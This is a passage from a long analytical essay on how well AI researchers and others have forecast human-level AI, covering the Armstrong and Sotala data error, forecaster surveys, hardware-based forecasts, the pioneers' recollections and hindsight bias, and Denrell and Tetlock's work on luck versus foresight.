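Katja Grace, who helped to run AI Impacts, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column separating experts from non-experts. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) concluded that the count of experts had probably come from a column recording how each forecaster had arrived at a date. One of the eight possible entries in that column was "expert authority", which appeared beside 62 predictions, exactly the number of supposed experts. Because the label described a method, it could include a journalist who relied on researchers and it left out AI researchers who gave an argument for a date.

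As a result, the theorist Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert, while the *Life* magazine journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert. In 1970 Darrach had quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, which Minsky vehemently denied saying. Schmidhuber, Good, Rodney Brooks, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups because each had more than one entry. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and explained that a misunderstanding after he coded the data had let a flawed conclusion into the paper.

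*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) had meanwhile repeated the general verdict that expert judgement about AI timelines is poor. That verdict does not depend on the spreadsheet alone, because the experts' dates often lay fifty years or more apart, so most of them must be wrong. But the error removes the evidence that experts predicted no better than other people, although it is not evidence that they predicted better.

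### Comparing groups of forecasters

AI Impacts removed duplicates and survey results from the collection and added some missing forecasts, for a total of 65. It then sorted the forecasters into AI researchers, futurists, others, and researchers working directly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with broad human-like ability. For each person, it recorded the earliest year by which their statement implied that human-level AI was more likely than not. Armstrong supplied new figures for how far ahead the same groups had forecast.

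| Group | Median year, forecasts before 2000 | Median year, forecasts since 2000 | Expected it in 10 to 25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | No forecasts | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 1988 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2036 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

Before 2000, AI researchers made worse forecasts than futurists. Half of the researchers' dates had passed by 1988, while the futurists' median date is still in the future. But this gap is mostly due to when the forecasts were made. Most of the seven researchers made theirs very early, and people in every period have tended to name dates a similar distance ahead, so the earlier forecasts generally named earlier dates. A futurist writing in 1995 also knew about the disappointments of the 1970s.

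In predictions made since 2000, AGI researchers have been the most optimistic builders, with a median date for human-level AI 18 years earlier than that of AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* suggests that AGI researchers may have known something their colleagues did not, or that people who think human-level AI is near may be more likely to work on it. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* favors the second explanation, estimating that the resulting bias makes experts' dates decades too early. AI progress since then makes that look less certain. If human-level AI arrives in the early 2030s, the AGI researchers will have been right, and correcting their forecast for bias will have made it worse.

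Only 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, six futurists and six others gave usable dates after 2000, so replacing two or three people could move a group's median by years.

### Where the collection came from

In *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*, Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts by origin and found that three sets of people supplied about 70 percent of them:

- Five came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971.
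- Eighteen came from a close-knit group of futurists who met on internet mailing lists in the 1990s.
- Twenty-three came from people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

That is 46 of 65, or 71 percent. (He lists 29 "other" forecasts, which would bring the total to 75, so that number is probably a slip for 19.)

Kruel, a transhumanist (someone who favours using technology to go beyond human limits), asked all his interviewees similar questions. His respondents included the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Timothy Gowers, the early AI scientist Nils Nilsson, the historian Richard Carrier, the neurobiologist Mark Changizi, and Shane Legg. Most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a forum created by MIRI, which also paid for the search that produced the collection. Muehlhauser suspects that collectors with contacts in machine learning would have found quite different forecasts.

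This makes the collection a poor basis for any claim about neural network researchers. Someone who cites it to show that "AI experts" are always 20 years out is mostly talking about the founders of symbolic AI (the rule-based approach), a circle of futurists and the people Kruel chose to write to. The collectors also found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. They found none from the seven pioneers in that period, which includes the whole revival of the 1980s. That fits the pioneers' papers, which almost never gave dates, but Muehlhauser came across several forecasts that the collectors had missed, so others may exist.

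### Surveys from 2009 to 2014

Later surveys polled larger or better-defined groups. By the start of 2015, AI Impacts knew of twelve surveys on the timing of human-level AI, including one of 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference. The wiki *Timeline of AI timelines* lists another by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in January 2011.

The most cited poll appears in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2025), a 2014 paper that they posted again in 2025. In 2012 and 2013 they polled several groups, 170 people in all. One group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. According to the paper, the 88 people on that group's list included about 15 from a workshop on philosophy and the web, many of whom did not reply. Another group had attended AGI conferences.

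In a separate review of AI timelines, Muehlhauser argued that only one surveyed group, the 100 most cited living AI scientists, was both chosen by an objective standard and made up of the right people. Just 29 of them replied. They were asked about human-level AI, defined as AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Their median answers were a 10 percent chance by 2024, 50 percent by 2050 and 90 percent by 2070. The mean date for a 50 percent chance was 2072, because a few people gave dates far in the future.

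| Survey | Who answered | Median year for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | 21 attendees | 2040 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2011 | Attendees of a conference on the effects of AGI | 2050 |
| Kruel, 2011–12 | AGI researchers | 2031 |
| Kruel, 2011–12 | Other AI researchers | 2062 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 29 of the 100 most cited AI scientists | 2050 |

None of these median dates has passed, so none has a timing ratio yet, but they can be used to judge how unusual the pioneers' forecasts were. Legg's date of about 2028 is only three years from the median of the AGI researchers Kruel interviewed, so if his forecast comes true, some of the credit will belong to others who thought much as he did. Hinton's 2015 forecast of "no sooner than 2070" was later than the median of either group of AI researchers in the table. He gave no sign of seeing human-level AI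 coming before other specialists did.

AI Impacts also compared surveys with public statements by similar people. Three of the seven surveys had medians 7 to 23 years later than the statements, and the other four roughly matched them. AI Impacts put the overall difference at around a decade, though Kruel's interviews are in both sets of data, which blurs the comparison. The difference probably arises because people with surprising views are keener to publish them. The pioneers' answers to journalists may therefore look more optimistic than the answers in an anonymous survey, even if both groups believed the same things.

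### Neural network researchers, symbolic AI and hardware forecasters

The data do not allow a proper comparison of neural network researchers with symbolic AI researchers, because none of the published tables sorts people by the kind of AI they worked on. At least two of the pioneers have forecasts in the data, Legg through Kruel's interviews and Schmidhuber through a 2007 paper that placed an "Omega point" in history at about 2040. Two people are not enough for a median, and neither date has passed. The best-known symbolic forecasts come from the 1950s and 1960s, and nearly all of their dates have passed, so any comparison would be between generations of researchers.

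The forecasters outside both camps are easier to assess, because Moravec and Kurzweil explained their method. They estimated how much computing the brain does, then worked out when a computer of that power would be affordable. If the brain performs *B* operations per second, today's money buys *C*, and computers double in power for the same price every *T* years, the wait is

years = *T* × log₂(*B* ÷ *C*)

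The answer depends heavily on *B*. In 1988, Moravec estimated the brain's speed at about 10¹³ operations per second, while the DARPA panels estimated 10¹⁶ connections processed per second, about a thousand times as much. That difference is about ten doublings, so at two years per doubling, the two estimates lead to dates about 20 years apart.

Moravec's 1988 forecast pointed to 2010. Computers got there early, since a Japanese supercomputer passed 10¹³ operations per second in 2002:

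14 ÷ 22 = 0.6

But human-level AI did not arrive in 2010, so the ratio for that prediction is at least 38 ÷ 22, or 1.7. In 2009 Moravec expected a computer as powerful as the brain to cost $1,000 in another 20 to 30 years. Kurzweil has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Language models can already fool people in short typed conversations, but that doesn't show they would pass a strict test with expert judges and hours of questioning, so his forecast is still open.

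Muehlhauser gave forecasting from hardware trends very little weight in 2016, partly because most AI scientists he had spoken to thought software would be the bottleneck. Deep learning's progress has since supported Moravec and Kurzweil more than those scientists, because so much of it came from faster chips and larger networks. If human-level AI arrives between 2028 and 2043, the window Hinton gave in 2024, Kurzweil's prediction of 2029 will have been closer than Hinton's prediction of 2070. However, the pioneers identified through their research the method that would use the computing power, which Kurzweil's graph did not show.

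Muehlhauser suspects that many surveyed experts had the dates of the hardware forecasters Moravec and Kurzweil in mind, so agreement between the two groups is weaker support than it seems.

### Forecasts that have come due

A fair test of machine learning researchers as a group requires predictions about events that happen soon enough to check. In 2016, just after the period of the pioneers' early forecasts, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues collected such predictions in a large survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The respondents expected AI to outperform people at translating languages by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026.

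ChatGPT could write a passable school essay at the end of 2022, about six and a half years after the survey:

6.5 ÷ 10 = 0.65

A teacher who wanted reliable facts and references would put the date later. Translation is harder to score because the result depends on the language and the kind of text, but 2024 looks about right for ordinary documents in widely spoken languages. These are respectable forecasts, and like the pioneers' better ones, they concerned specific tasks and covered ten years or less. But the survey had no matching group of outsiders, so it can't show whether builders forecast better than outsiders do. A later survey by Grace's team, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), cautions that its respondents are experts in AI research, not necessarily in forecasting it.

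Recent attempts to score old forecasts have mostly collected failures. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, from August 2026, lists 44 missed predictions, 21 of them made since 2016, by 30 named people. It is useful for checking what a person promised and by when, but it leaves out forecasts that came true, so someone who missed two of fifty predictions would look worse than someone who missed their only one.

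## How the pioneers later described what they had expected

In recent years several pioneers have talked at length in interviews about what they expected in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s. Their accounts are valuable because they include private hopes and promises that never reached print. But unlike survey answers written down at the time, these accounts come from people who already know how things turned out, so they need checking against records from the period wherever such records exist.

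### What knowing the outcome does to memory

Psychologists call the main danger hindsight bias: people who know what happened tend to believe they had expected it. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth measured this in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975). Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students in Israel how likely various outcomes were, for instance that Nixon would meet Mao Zedong at least once. Weeks or months after the trips, they asked the same students to remember or reconstruct the probabilities they had given, and to say which events they thought had happened. The size of the bias for each event is

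remembered probability − original probability

Students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to the other events. For example, a student who had given the meeting with Mao a 40 percent chance might remember having said 60.

If the same thing happens over decades, the pioneers probably remember being more confident of success than they were. Their memories of having been sure are therefore weak evidence unless a document supports them. Memories of having been surprised or wrong deserve more weight because they run against this bias, but they aren't fully reliable either, since a scientist's public warning about AI is more compelling if AI surprised even him.

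People also misremember details that don't affect anyone's reputation. Tom Mitchell, a former colleague of Hinton's, recounts in *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the history of the field, that Hinton told him the family-tree network had learned from 104 examples and been tested on eight. Hinton's 1986 paper reports 100 training examples and four test examples, though he may have been thinking of a later version of the experiment.

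### Six months at a time

In June 2024 Hinton gave the University of Edinburgh an interview about his years there as a graduate student. His supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, was an eminent chemist who had taken up neural networks but gave up on them at about the time Hinton arrived in 1972. Hinton remembers that they argued a great deal, and that he promised to switch to symbolic AI if he couldn't make neural networks work in six months. Each time, he needed another six months. He said it was lucky that he had not told Longuet-Higgins "it's actually going to take 50 years".

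If the promise counted as a forecast, and the wait really was 50 years, its timing ratio would be

50 ÷ 0.5 = 100

That ratio would be far worse than any other here, but the promise can't fairly be scored. The only source for it is Hinton's own recollection, and "work" could have meant anything from a decent thesis result to a machine that understood language. He may also have said six months because it was the longest extension he could get. The 50-year figure comes from hindsight, counting from 1972 to the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Still, nothing in the story suggests that he knew at the time how long he would have to wait.

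Hinton originally had a more ambitious plan for his thesis, which was to build a system called LUDWIG. The name stood for Language Understanding Device Without Innate Grammar and partly honoured the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Before Edinburgh, Hinton had worked on a project that recorded a sixth of a million utterances by small children to test Noam Chomsky's theory that language is innate, which he thought was rubbish. Today's language models learn grammar from examples without built-in rules, so if he remembers the plan correctly, he was right about the direction earlier than any of his papers suggest. But he thought one student could build such a system for a doctorate. Steve Isard, who in effect became his adviser, suggested that he try something simpler, such as recognising handwritten characters, and Hinton spent many years on that.

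A printout that Hinton found a couple of years before the interview supports one of his Edinburgh memories. In 1973 he gave his first talk, about a small network that could do recursion, in which a procedure interrupts itself to run another copy of itself and then resumes where it left off. His network drew a capital I by first drawing a T and then adding a stroke along the bottom, and a short-term memory stored what it had been doing before the interruption. The program evidently ran, but Hinton had to specify what every group of units should do at every step, because nobody knew how to train units in the middle of a network. He recalls that the audience couldn't see why anyone would bother.

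### Backpropagation as "a silly idea"

Hinton's memories of the 1980s are less flattering to him, which makes them more believable. He told Mitchell that he had been a co-author of the books in which David Rumelhart and James McClelland presented the new work on neural networks. He dropped out shortly before publication because he had decided that Boltzmann machines were the future and that backpropagation was "a silly idea". He now calls this a mistake. He told the Nobel Prize organization that he and Sejnowski were so hopeful about the Boltzmann machine that they agreed to split the prize money if only one of them won.

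Hinton gave a consistent account in his 2012 online course. He said that he, Rumelhart and Williams had worked out backpropagation in 1981, found that it did poorly on the first problem they tried, and abandoned it. In 1985, he said, he went back to the same problem and found that the method worked pretty well. So for about four years, three people who later made backpropagation famous did not think it worth pursuing.

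After the 1986 paper, doubt gave way to great confidence. "We thought, we can solve everything," Hinton told Mitchell. They expected that, with plenty of training data, backpropagation would learn whatever features a task needed, and that it would also learn to make good use of parallel computers, which were hard to program. The paper makes no claim that bold. Later success may have led him to exaggerate that confidence, but according to the passage added to the AlexNet paper, supporters did expect a great deal in the 1980s, so the excitement was probably real. In an interview with the writer Martin Ford, excerpted by Packt, Hinton likewise said that backpropagation had been overhyped then and had achieved less than people hoped.

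These private expectations would have made poor forecasts. If Hinton had published "we can solve everything" in 1986 and predicted it would happen within ten years, critics would now quote it alongside the claims about the perceptron. The pioneers' record in print is good partly because they left these expectations out.

### Why neural networks failed in the 1990s

In his 2012 online course, Hinton said backpropagation had disappointed because computers were thousands of times too slow, labelled data sets were hundreds of times too small, and the networks were too small, with starting weights that were typically too low. He said the popular explanation, that backpropagation could not make use of many layers, was largely wrong.

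The figure for computers holds up. AlexNet trained at about 480 billion connections per second, while the computers that researchers used for neural networks in 1988 managed roughly 10 million:

480 billion ÷ 10 million = 48,000

If computers doubled in speed every two years, they would have been about 11 times faster by 1995, which still leaves a gap of more than 4,000 times. The figure for data depends on the task. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled pictures. The standard collection of handwritten digits in the 1990s had 60,000 for training, 20 times fewer, while Caltech 101, a well-known collection of photographs from 2003, had about 9,000, roughly 130 times fewer.

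This was a good explanation in 2012. If Hinton had said in 1995 that the method was sound and needed computers a few thousand times faster, that would have been a remarkable forecast, because anyone could have turned it into a date. If computer speed doubles every two years, a 4,000-fold increase takes 24 years, so the forecast would have pointed to 2019, though graphics processors would have made it come true earlier.

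No such statement by Hinton from the 1990s is known, and other people's remarks contain only parts of it. The DARPA panels had warned in 1988 that computers were holding the field back, but they expected the problem to ease within six years. In 1995 Leon Cooper and his colleagues thought that plentiful hardware was arriving. Jackel's side of that year's wager with Vapnik referred to large data sets, but in Hinton's account of the terms neither man said that networks needed more data or faster computers. LeCun, Bottou, Bengio and Haffner came closest in 1998, when they listed cheap, fast machines and large databases among the reasons why learning was replacing hand-designed rules. However, they described both as already available for tasks such as reading handwriting, and did not say that ordinary photographs would need vastly more.

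When Mitchell described the following years as a long wait for more data and computing power, Hinton added that they had waited "not realizing that that was the main problem".

Hinton has also explained the failure in different ways. In 2006 and 2007, the pioneers thought the obstacle was training deep networks from a random start, and they offered unsupervised pretraining as the remedy. In the 2012 course, he put slow computers and small data sets first. In a magazine interview excerpted by the blog New Savanna (2019), he returned to the earlier explanation: the big disappointment of the 1980s was that most networks with many layers couldn't be trained, and in about 2005 he found a way to train them without labels. With Mitchell, he again put data and computing first and called better units and other improvements "little problems". Each account is partly true, but the importance of each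 cause was much easier to judge after 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet competition without depending on pretraining.

### The question about scale

In the 1970s or 1980s, it would have seemed strange to ask what would happen if a neural network were made a million times larger, and Hinton's University of Edinburgh interview helps explain why. In it, he discussed the 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill, which severely criticised AI research and led to deep cuts to it in Britain. Lighthill thought the methods of the time could never cope with the number of possibilities in real problems, while John McCarthy thought symbolic programs could in principle compute anything. According to Hinton, both thought computers could plausibly become a hundred or even a thousand times faster, but not a million.

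In fact, anyone who took Moore's Law at face value could have calculated the date. A million is about 2²⁰, so it takes 20 doublings:

20 × 2 years = 40 years

Forty years from 1973 is 2013, a year after AlexNet. Few people expected the trend to last that long. Hinton doesn't say that he did, but he describes the assumption as reasonable.

Stephen Hanson, a researcher who remembers the 1980s work, made a similar point in a conversation with Hinton published by AIhub. He said that if he had travelled from the 1980s to around 2012, the new systems would have looked to him like backpropagation "in huge networks". Well-trained researchers in the 1980s had reason not to ask about networks that size, because they couldn't build them and, by the standards of statistics, such networks should have failed.

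In 2016 Hinton said that AI would not have human-level abilities until networks had as many adjustable connections as the brain. He put that number at a thousand trillion, about a million times more than the largest networks then had. Later that year he speculated that a trillion might be enough. He told Robinson that faster computers and bigger data sets were sure to keep progress going, but he had doubts about the types of network developed so far. In 2020, after GPT-3 had appeared, he still thought AI needed both a massive increase in scale and several more conceptual breakthroughs on the level of the transformer. These remarks fit his later willingness to give Sutskever more credit than himself for believing in the value of size. They also don't look foolish, since language models have improved through new training methods as well as growth.

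### Sutskever's memory of 2010

Sutskever remembers being convinced earlier. In an interview recorded before the pandemic, he told the podcaster Fridman, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that in about 2010 or 2011 he had put two facts together. His fellow student James Martens had trained a ten-layer network from scratch, without pretraining. And a person can recognise an object in about a tenth of a second, in which time a brain cell can fire only about ten times:

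0.1 second ÷ 0.01 second per firing = 10 steps

Sutskever reasoned that a network with ten layers also works in ten steps, so it should be able to do the same job. He concluded that a very big network trained on a lot of labelled data "must succeed". His main doubt was whether there would be enough computing power, and Krizhevsky's fast programs for graphics processors resolved it.

This is the clearest memory of correct foresight any of the seven has offered, and it has some support. Hinton independently told Mitchell that it was Sutskever who realised backpropagation would win the ImageNet contest. Hinton also said that LeCun had seen the same opportunity, but that the students and researchers in LeCun's laboratory all declined to work on it. The 2012 paper, which Sutskever co-wrote, predicted that faster processors and bigger data sets would improve results.

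But Sutskever wrote more hesitantly at the time than "must succeed" suggests. In 2011 he, Martens and Hinton wrote only that brute force might possibly be enough for better language models, and the quality of their network's text surprised them. In 2012 he and his co-authors still expected pretraining to help. He told Fridman that he had relied on the principle that a network will not merely memorise its examples if it has more data than adjustable weights. But AlexNet, which he helped to build, had about 50 weights for every training picture, so the principle could not have reassured him about it. He said he had expected altered copies of the pictures to solve that problem. The mismatch between his memory and the papers is consistent with hindsight bias, although scientists are also more cautious in print than in their own thinking.

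Even if he remembers the strength of his conviction correctly, he held it one or two years before the result, and it concerned recognising pictures. It did not prepare him for everything that followed. In November 2025 he opened a conversation with the podcaster Patel by saying it was crazy "that all of this is real", and compared it to science fiction. He has the best claim of any researcher to have foreseen the value of size, but according to The Decoder he also called 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and argued that the field now needed fundamental research again.

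### Surprise at the results

The other pioneers recalled a good deal of surprise. Bengio told Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, that for his master's thesis in the 1980s he had trained a Boltzmann machine to recognise spoken syllables. Hinton, an outside examiner, wrote something like "This should not work." It worked better than Hinton expected, and Bengio needed a few years to understand why. Bengio added that experiments in the field had come before theory. LeCun recalled in the same article that when he read Hinton and Sejnowski's 1983 paper as a student, he thought they were the only people in the world who understood that machines needed learning algorithms. His recollection shows what he valued, but not when he expected learning algorithms to succeed.

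Rothman also writes, without quoting Hinton, that Hinton thought of neural networks as a project that might take a century and bear fruit after his death, and that he did not foresee how fast they would improve. This agrees well with Hinton's 2015 estimate, which put human-level AI no earlier than 2070, since a century from 1972 ends in 2072. In Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* (2023), Hinton said he had believed for 50 years that the brain would remain superior to AI for the foreseeable future. "I suddenly decided I was wrong," he said. His answers from 2015 and 2016 support his account of that earlier belief.

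A century-long wait is harder to reconcile with "we can solve everything" in 1986, or with promises of results in six months. Perhaps Hinton expected rapid success on particular problems and a very long wait for anything like a mind, which would match the forecasts he gave in 2015. Or his mood may have changed from one decade to the next, and a single summary of 50 years leaves out those changes.

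Hinton's financial decisions are further evidence of what he expected, because people are often more careful with money than with words. He told Mitchell that he bought no Nvidia shares in 2009, when he was urging other researchers to buy its processors, and that he would be a billionaire if he had. In 2012 he and his two students set up a small company and auctioned it to the large technology firms, with no idea what it was worth. When the bidding reached $44 million, they were "completely amazed" and stopped the auction so that they could work at Google. Their amazement suggests that even after AlexNet, Hinton did not foresee how valuable the technology would become, though stopping the auction does not, since choosing pleasant colleagues over more money is sensible at any price.

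One of his memories doesn't match what he said at the time. He told Mitchell that by about 2015, after neural networks had begun to translate well, it was clear they "were going to do everything, including language". Yet in late 2016 he said it might be a very long time before computers understood poetry, jokes or satire as well as people do. The translation results did impress him, and he had named text as an exciting area in 2014. But "clear" is stronger than anything he said then, and the error is in the direction Fischhoff and Beyth would have predicted. Just before making this claim to Mitchell, he had said that in 2012 neither the big companies nor his own group realised the method would work for language.

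### Who tells the story of foresight

Hinton sometimes presents himself as the man who was right when everyone else was wrong. He told the Nobel Prize organization that two childhood experiences helped him persist. He was an unbeliever at a Christian school, and he heard his father discuss continental drift on the radio when nearly all geologists rejected it. He compared the geologists with the AI researchers who dismissed neural networks.

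Hinton's comparison with Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift, is more exact than he may have intended. Wegener was right that the continents move, but the forces he suggested were far too weak to move them, and he died decades before most geologists accepted the idea. Hinton's story gives him the same kind of credit, for holding to a correct belief under pressure, but in it he does not claim to have known how or when neural networks would succeed.

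Journalists have often simplified the story. Maclean's, in *The meaning of AlphaGo, the AI program that beat a Go champ*, wrote that the AI establishment had dismissed neural networks as bunk while Hinton and others pressed forward. Toronto Life wrote that there is "no greater authority on AI" than Hinton, in an article that also reports that he changed his mind after 50 years. Rothman said on the radio that Hinton had been proved right, but had reported in print that the speed of progress caught Hinton unprepared. Readers who remember only Hinton's persistence and prizes will think him more far-sighted than his own interviews suggest.

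When Mitchell praised the many former Hinton students who now lead the field, Hinton answered that this part of his success was basically luck. Stanford, Berkeley and MIT had nobody working on neural networks, he said, so the good students who believed in them had only a few people to go to.

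## How much foresight a correct long-shot bet shows

Someone who backs an unlikely winner may have seen what everyone else missed, but when many people make long-shot bets, a few will win by luck and look just as far-sighted. Researchers have tried to distinguish foresight from luck by studying economists and political experts, who make enough forecasts to score.

### Why a correct bold forecast can be a bad sign

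Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argued that calling a rare event correctly can be a sign of poor judgement. Their reasoning depends on the base rate, which is how often such events happen at all. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 new technologies transform their field. Early results look exciting for 80 percent of those 20, but also for 20 percent of the other 980. That makes 16 future successes and 196 future disappointments that look exciting, so the chance that an exciting technology will succeed is

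16 ÷ (16 + 196) = 7.5 percent

A careful forecaster therefore predicts failure every time. She is wrong about only 20 technologies in 1,000, but she never foresees a success. An excitable forecaster predicts success whenever the early results look good. He foresees 16 of the 20 successes but makes 200 mistakes, ten times as many as she does. If people remember only the successes, he will have the better reputation.

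Denrell and Fang reached this conclusion with a formal model, then tested it in two laboratory experiments and on real forecasts from a Wall Street Journal survey. The survey asks about 50 economists every six months to predict inflation, unemployment and similar figures. According to *That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011), they used the surveys from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted a forecast as extreme if it was 20 percent above or below the average forecast. Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes had worse records overall. According to *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013), the economist who correctly predicted six extreme outcomes, more than anyone else, missed the actual figures by 41.5 percent, while the others missed by 17.4 percent on average.

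One of the economists, Sung Won Sohn, came first in a survey after correctly forecasting high inflation. He had visited a jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, and concluded that people must have money to spend. In the two previous surveys he had come 43rd and 49th out of 55.

The finance blog Daily Speculations objected that three years of data were too few, which is fair, since a six-monthly survey has only seven rounds in that time. It also argued that chance alone would produce the main result, a correlation of 0.53 between an economist's score on extreme calls and his average error. But this largely restates Denrell and Fang's point. People who make many extreme forecasts will be right about more extreme events and will also make bigger errors, which is why a spectacular success is such weak evidence of good judgement.

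People also tend to check forecasts only after something dramatic has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) points out that this makes always predicting disaster a worthwhile strategy. Interest in who foresaw deep learning likewise began after it had succeeded.

Denrell applies his conclusion only to some activities. He says a lucky amateur can't win the Olympic 100 metres because sprinting depends so heavily on skill, whereas chance has far more influence on share trading and new companies. Research is somewhere in between, because making a neural network work takes skill, but the pioneers could not control when graphics chips would become fast enough or whether somebody would label millions of pictures.

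The pioneers also made far fewer forecasts than the economists, so nobody can calculate an average error for them. But Hinton's other big research commitments look a little like a bold forecaster's record. He backed Boltzmann machines, layer-by-layer pretraining and capsules, and none of them became a standard way to build AI. In research this may be a good record, because one great success can outweigh all the failures. A bet with a 7.5 percent chance of winning is worth making if it pays more than about 13 times the stake. A researcher can therefore sensibly spend years on an approach that he expects to fail, and the fact that he chose it doesn't prove that he predicted success.

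### Expert judgement and fame

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a much larger test, which lasted almost 20 years. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, report that some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 forecasts. As Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, explains, each question had three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or above that. The experts divided ten points among the three according to how likely they thought each was. (Some accounts give a total of more than 80,000 predictions, probably because they count each of the three probabilities separately.)

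The average expert did only slightly better than someone who gave all three outcomes equal odds, and slightly worse than the simple rule of assuming that recent trends would continue. Experts were no more accurate in their own field than outside it. But they easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, which critics of experts seldom mention.

Accuracy depended mainly on how the experts thought. Tetlock used "hedgehogs" for experts who applied one big idea to everything and "foxes" for those who combined many smaller ideas. The foxes forecast better, and when an event surprised them, they changed their beliefs by about 59 percent of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19 percent for the hedgehogs.

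Famous experts tended to be more overconfident. Tetlock (2006), in *Expert political judgment*, found that people who weighed both sides of a question were less overconfident (correlation 0.37) and less famous (correlation 0.28). The link with fame is weak, since thinking style and fame share only about 8 percent of their variation (0.28 squared). Tetlock thought the influence ran both ways, because confident experts are more quotable and may seek more attention. Gardner and Tetlock put the value of doctorates, tenured professorships and Nobel Prizes in political and economic forecasting at "disconcertingly close to zero".

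It is uncertain how far this applies to computer scientists. In Bet On It's *Tackling Tetlock*, the economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock left out questions the experts would have thought too easy, which makes them look worse than they are. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* describes a study closer to the pioneers' situation, in which Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked academics to predict experiments. The academics had to say which of 15 incentives would make people work hardest at a boring task. Their average forecast was quite accurate, but those with higher academic rank or more citations did no better than the rest. So the pioneers' expertise may well help them predict technical results, but their prizes are a poor guide to which of them will predict best.

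The pioneers do not fit neatly into either of Tetlock's groups. Hinton's lifelong reliance on the example of the brain resembles a hedgehog's big idea. Tetlock (2007), in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, grants that hedgehogs are occasionally right about the most far-fetched events, such as the civil war in Yugoslavia, but they also make many false predictions, such as of global depressions. In 2023, however, Hinton said he expected AI smarter than people decades sooner than he had before, a far bigger change of mind than hedgehogs usually make.

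### What success does to the probability of foresight

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a successful choice should count. Suppose one researcher in ten has real foresight. Researchers with foresight choose the winning approach half the time, and the others choose it one time in ten. Out of 1,000 researchers, 100 have foresight and 50 of those choose the winner. Of the other 900, 90 choose it by luck. The probability that a successful researcher has foresight is therefore

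50 ÷ (50 + 90) = 36 percent

Success has more than tripled the probability, from 10 percent, but most of the successful researchers were still lucky.

Now suppose that all 140 also gave a date for their success. Those with foresight miss it half the time and the others 80 percent of the time, so 25 of the 50 miss it and 72 of the 90. For a researcher who chose well but missed the date, the probability is

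25 ÷ (25 + 72) = 26 percent

If the researcher also gets the date right, the probability rises to 25 ÷ (25 + 18), or 58 percent. A researcher who never gave a date stays at 36 percent, assuming that people with foresight avoid dates as often as everyone else. Most of the pioneers gave no date for most of their predictions before 2015.

All these numbers are invented, so the table below shows how much the answer depends on them. Each row changes only one assumption.

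| Assumption changed | Probability of foresight after success | After success and a missed date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 26% |
| One researcher in 100 has foresight | 5% | 3% |
| Three researchers in ten have foresight | 68% | 57% |
| Others choose the winner 30% of the time | 16% | 10% |
| Others choose the winner 1% of the time | 85% | 78% |
| Both groups miss dates equally often | 36% | 36% |
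| People with foresight choose the winner only 5% of the time | 5% | 3% |

The probability that the pioneers had foresight depends heavily on how easily someone could have chosen neural networks by luck. Their success is strong evidence of good judgement only if hardly anyone without it would have made the same bet.

The last row describes the situation that worried Denrell and Fang. If sensible people rarely back long shots, a successful long shot lowers the probability of foresight from 10 percent to 5. This also explains Denrell's counterintuitive claim that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke. With the original assumptions, two independent successes would raise the probability of foresight to 74 percent, but if bold forecasters are mostly poor ones, a second success lowers it below 5 percent.

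The seven pioneers all backed neural networks, so they all succeeded when neural networks did. Their successes are therefore not seven independent pieces of evidence of foresight.

### The case for the pioneers

Sohn based his forecast on one conversation about jeans, whereas the pioneers had a serious argument, that the brain proves networks can learn. This argument was just as good in 1995, when results were disappointing, because it did not depend on exciting early results. Bengio and LeCun's 2007 case against shallow methods was more technical, and AlexNet's results soon confirmed it for photographs. Someone who gives a sound reason in advance is less likely to have been lucky than someone who only names the winner.

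They also held their view for decades while most of the field disagreed. If as few researchers shared it as Hinton remembers, the row of the table in which other researchers choose the winner 1 percent of the time applies, and the probability of foresight is 85 percent.

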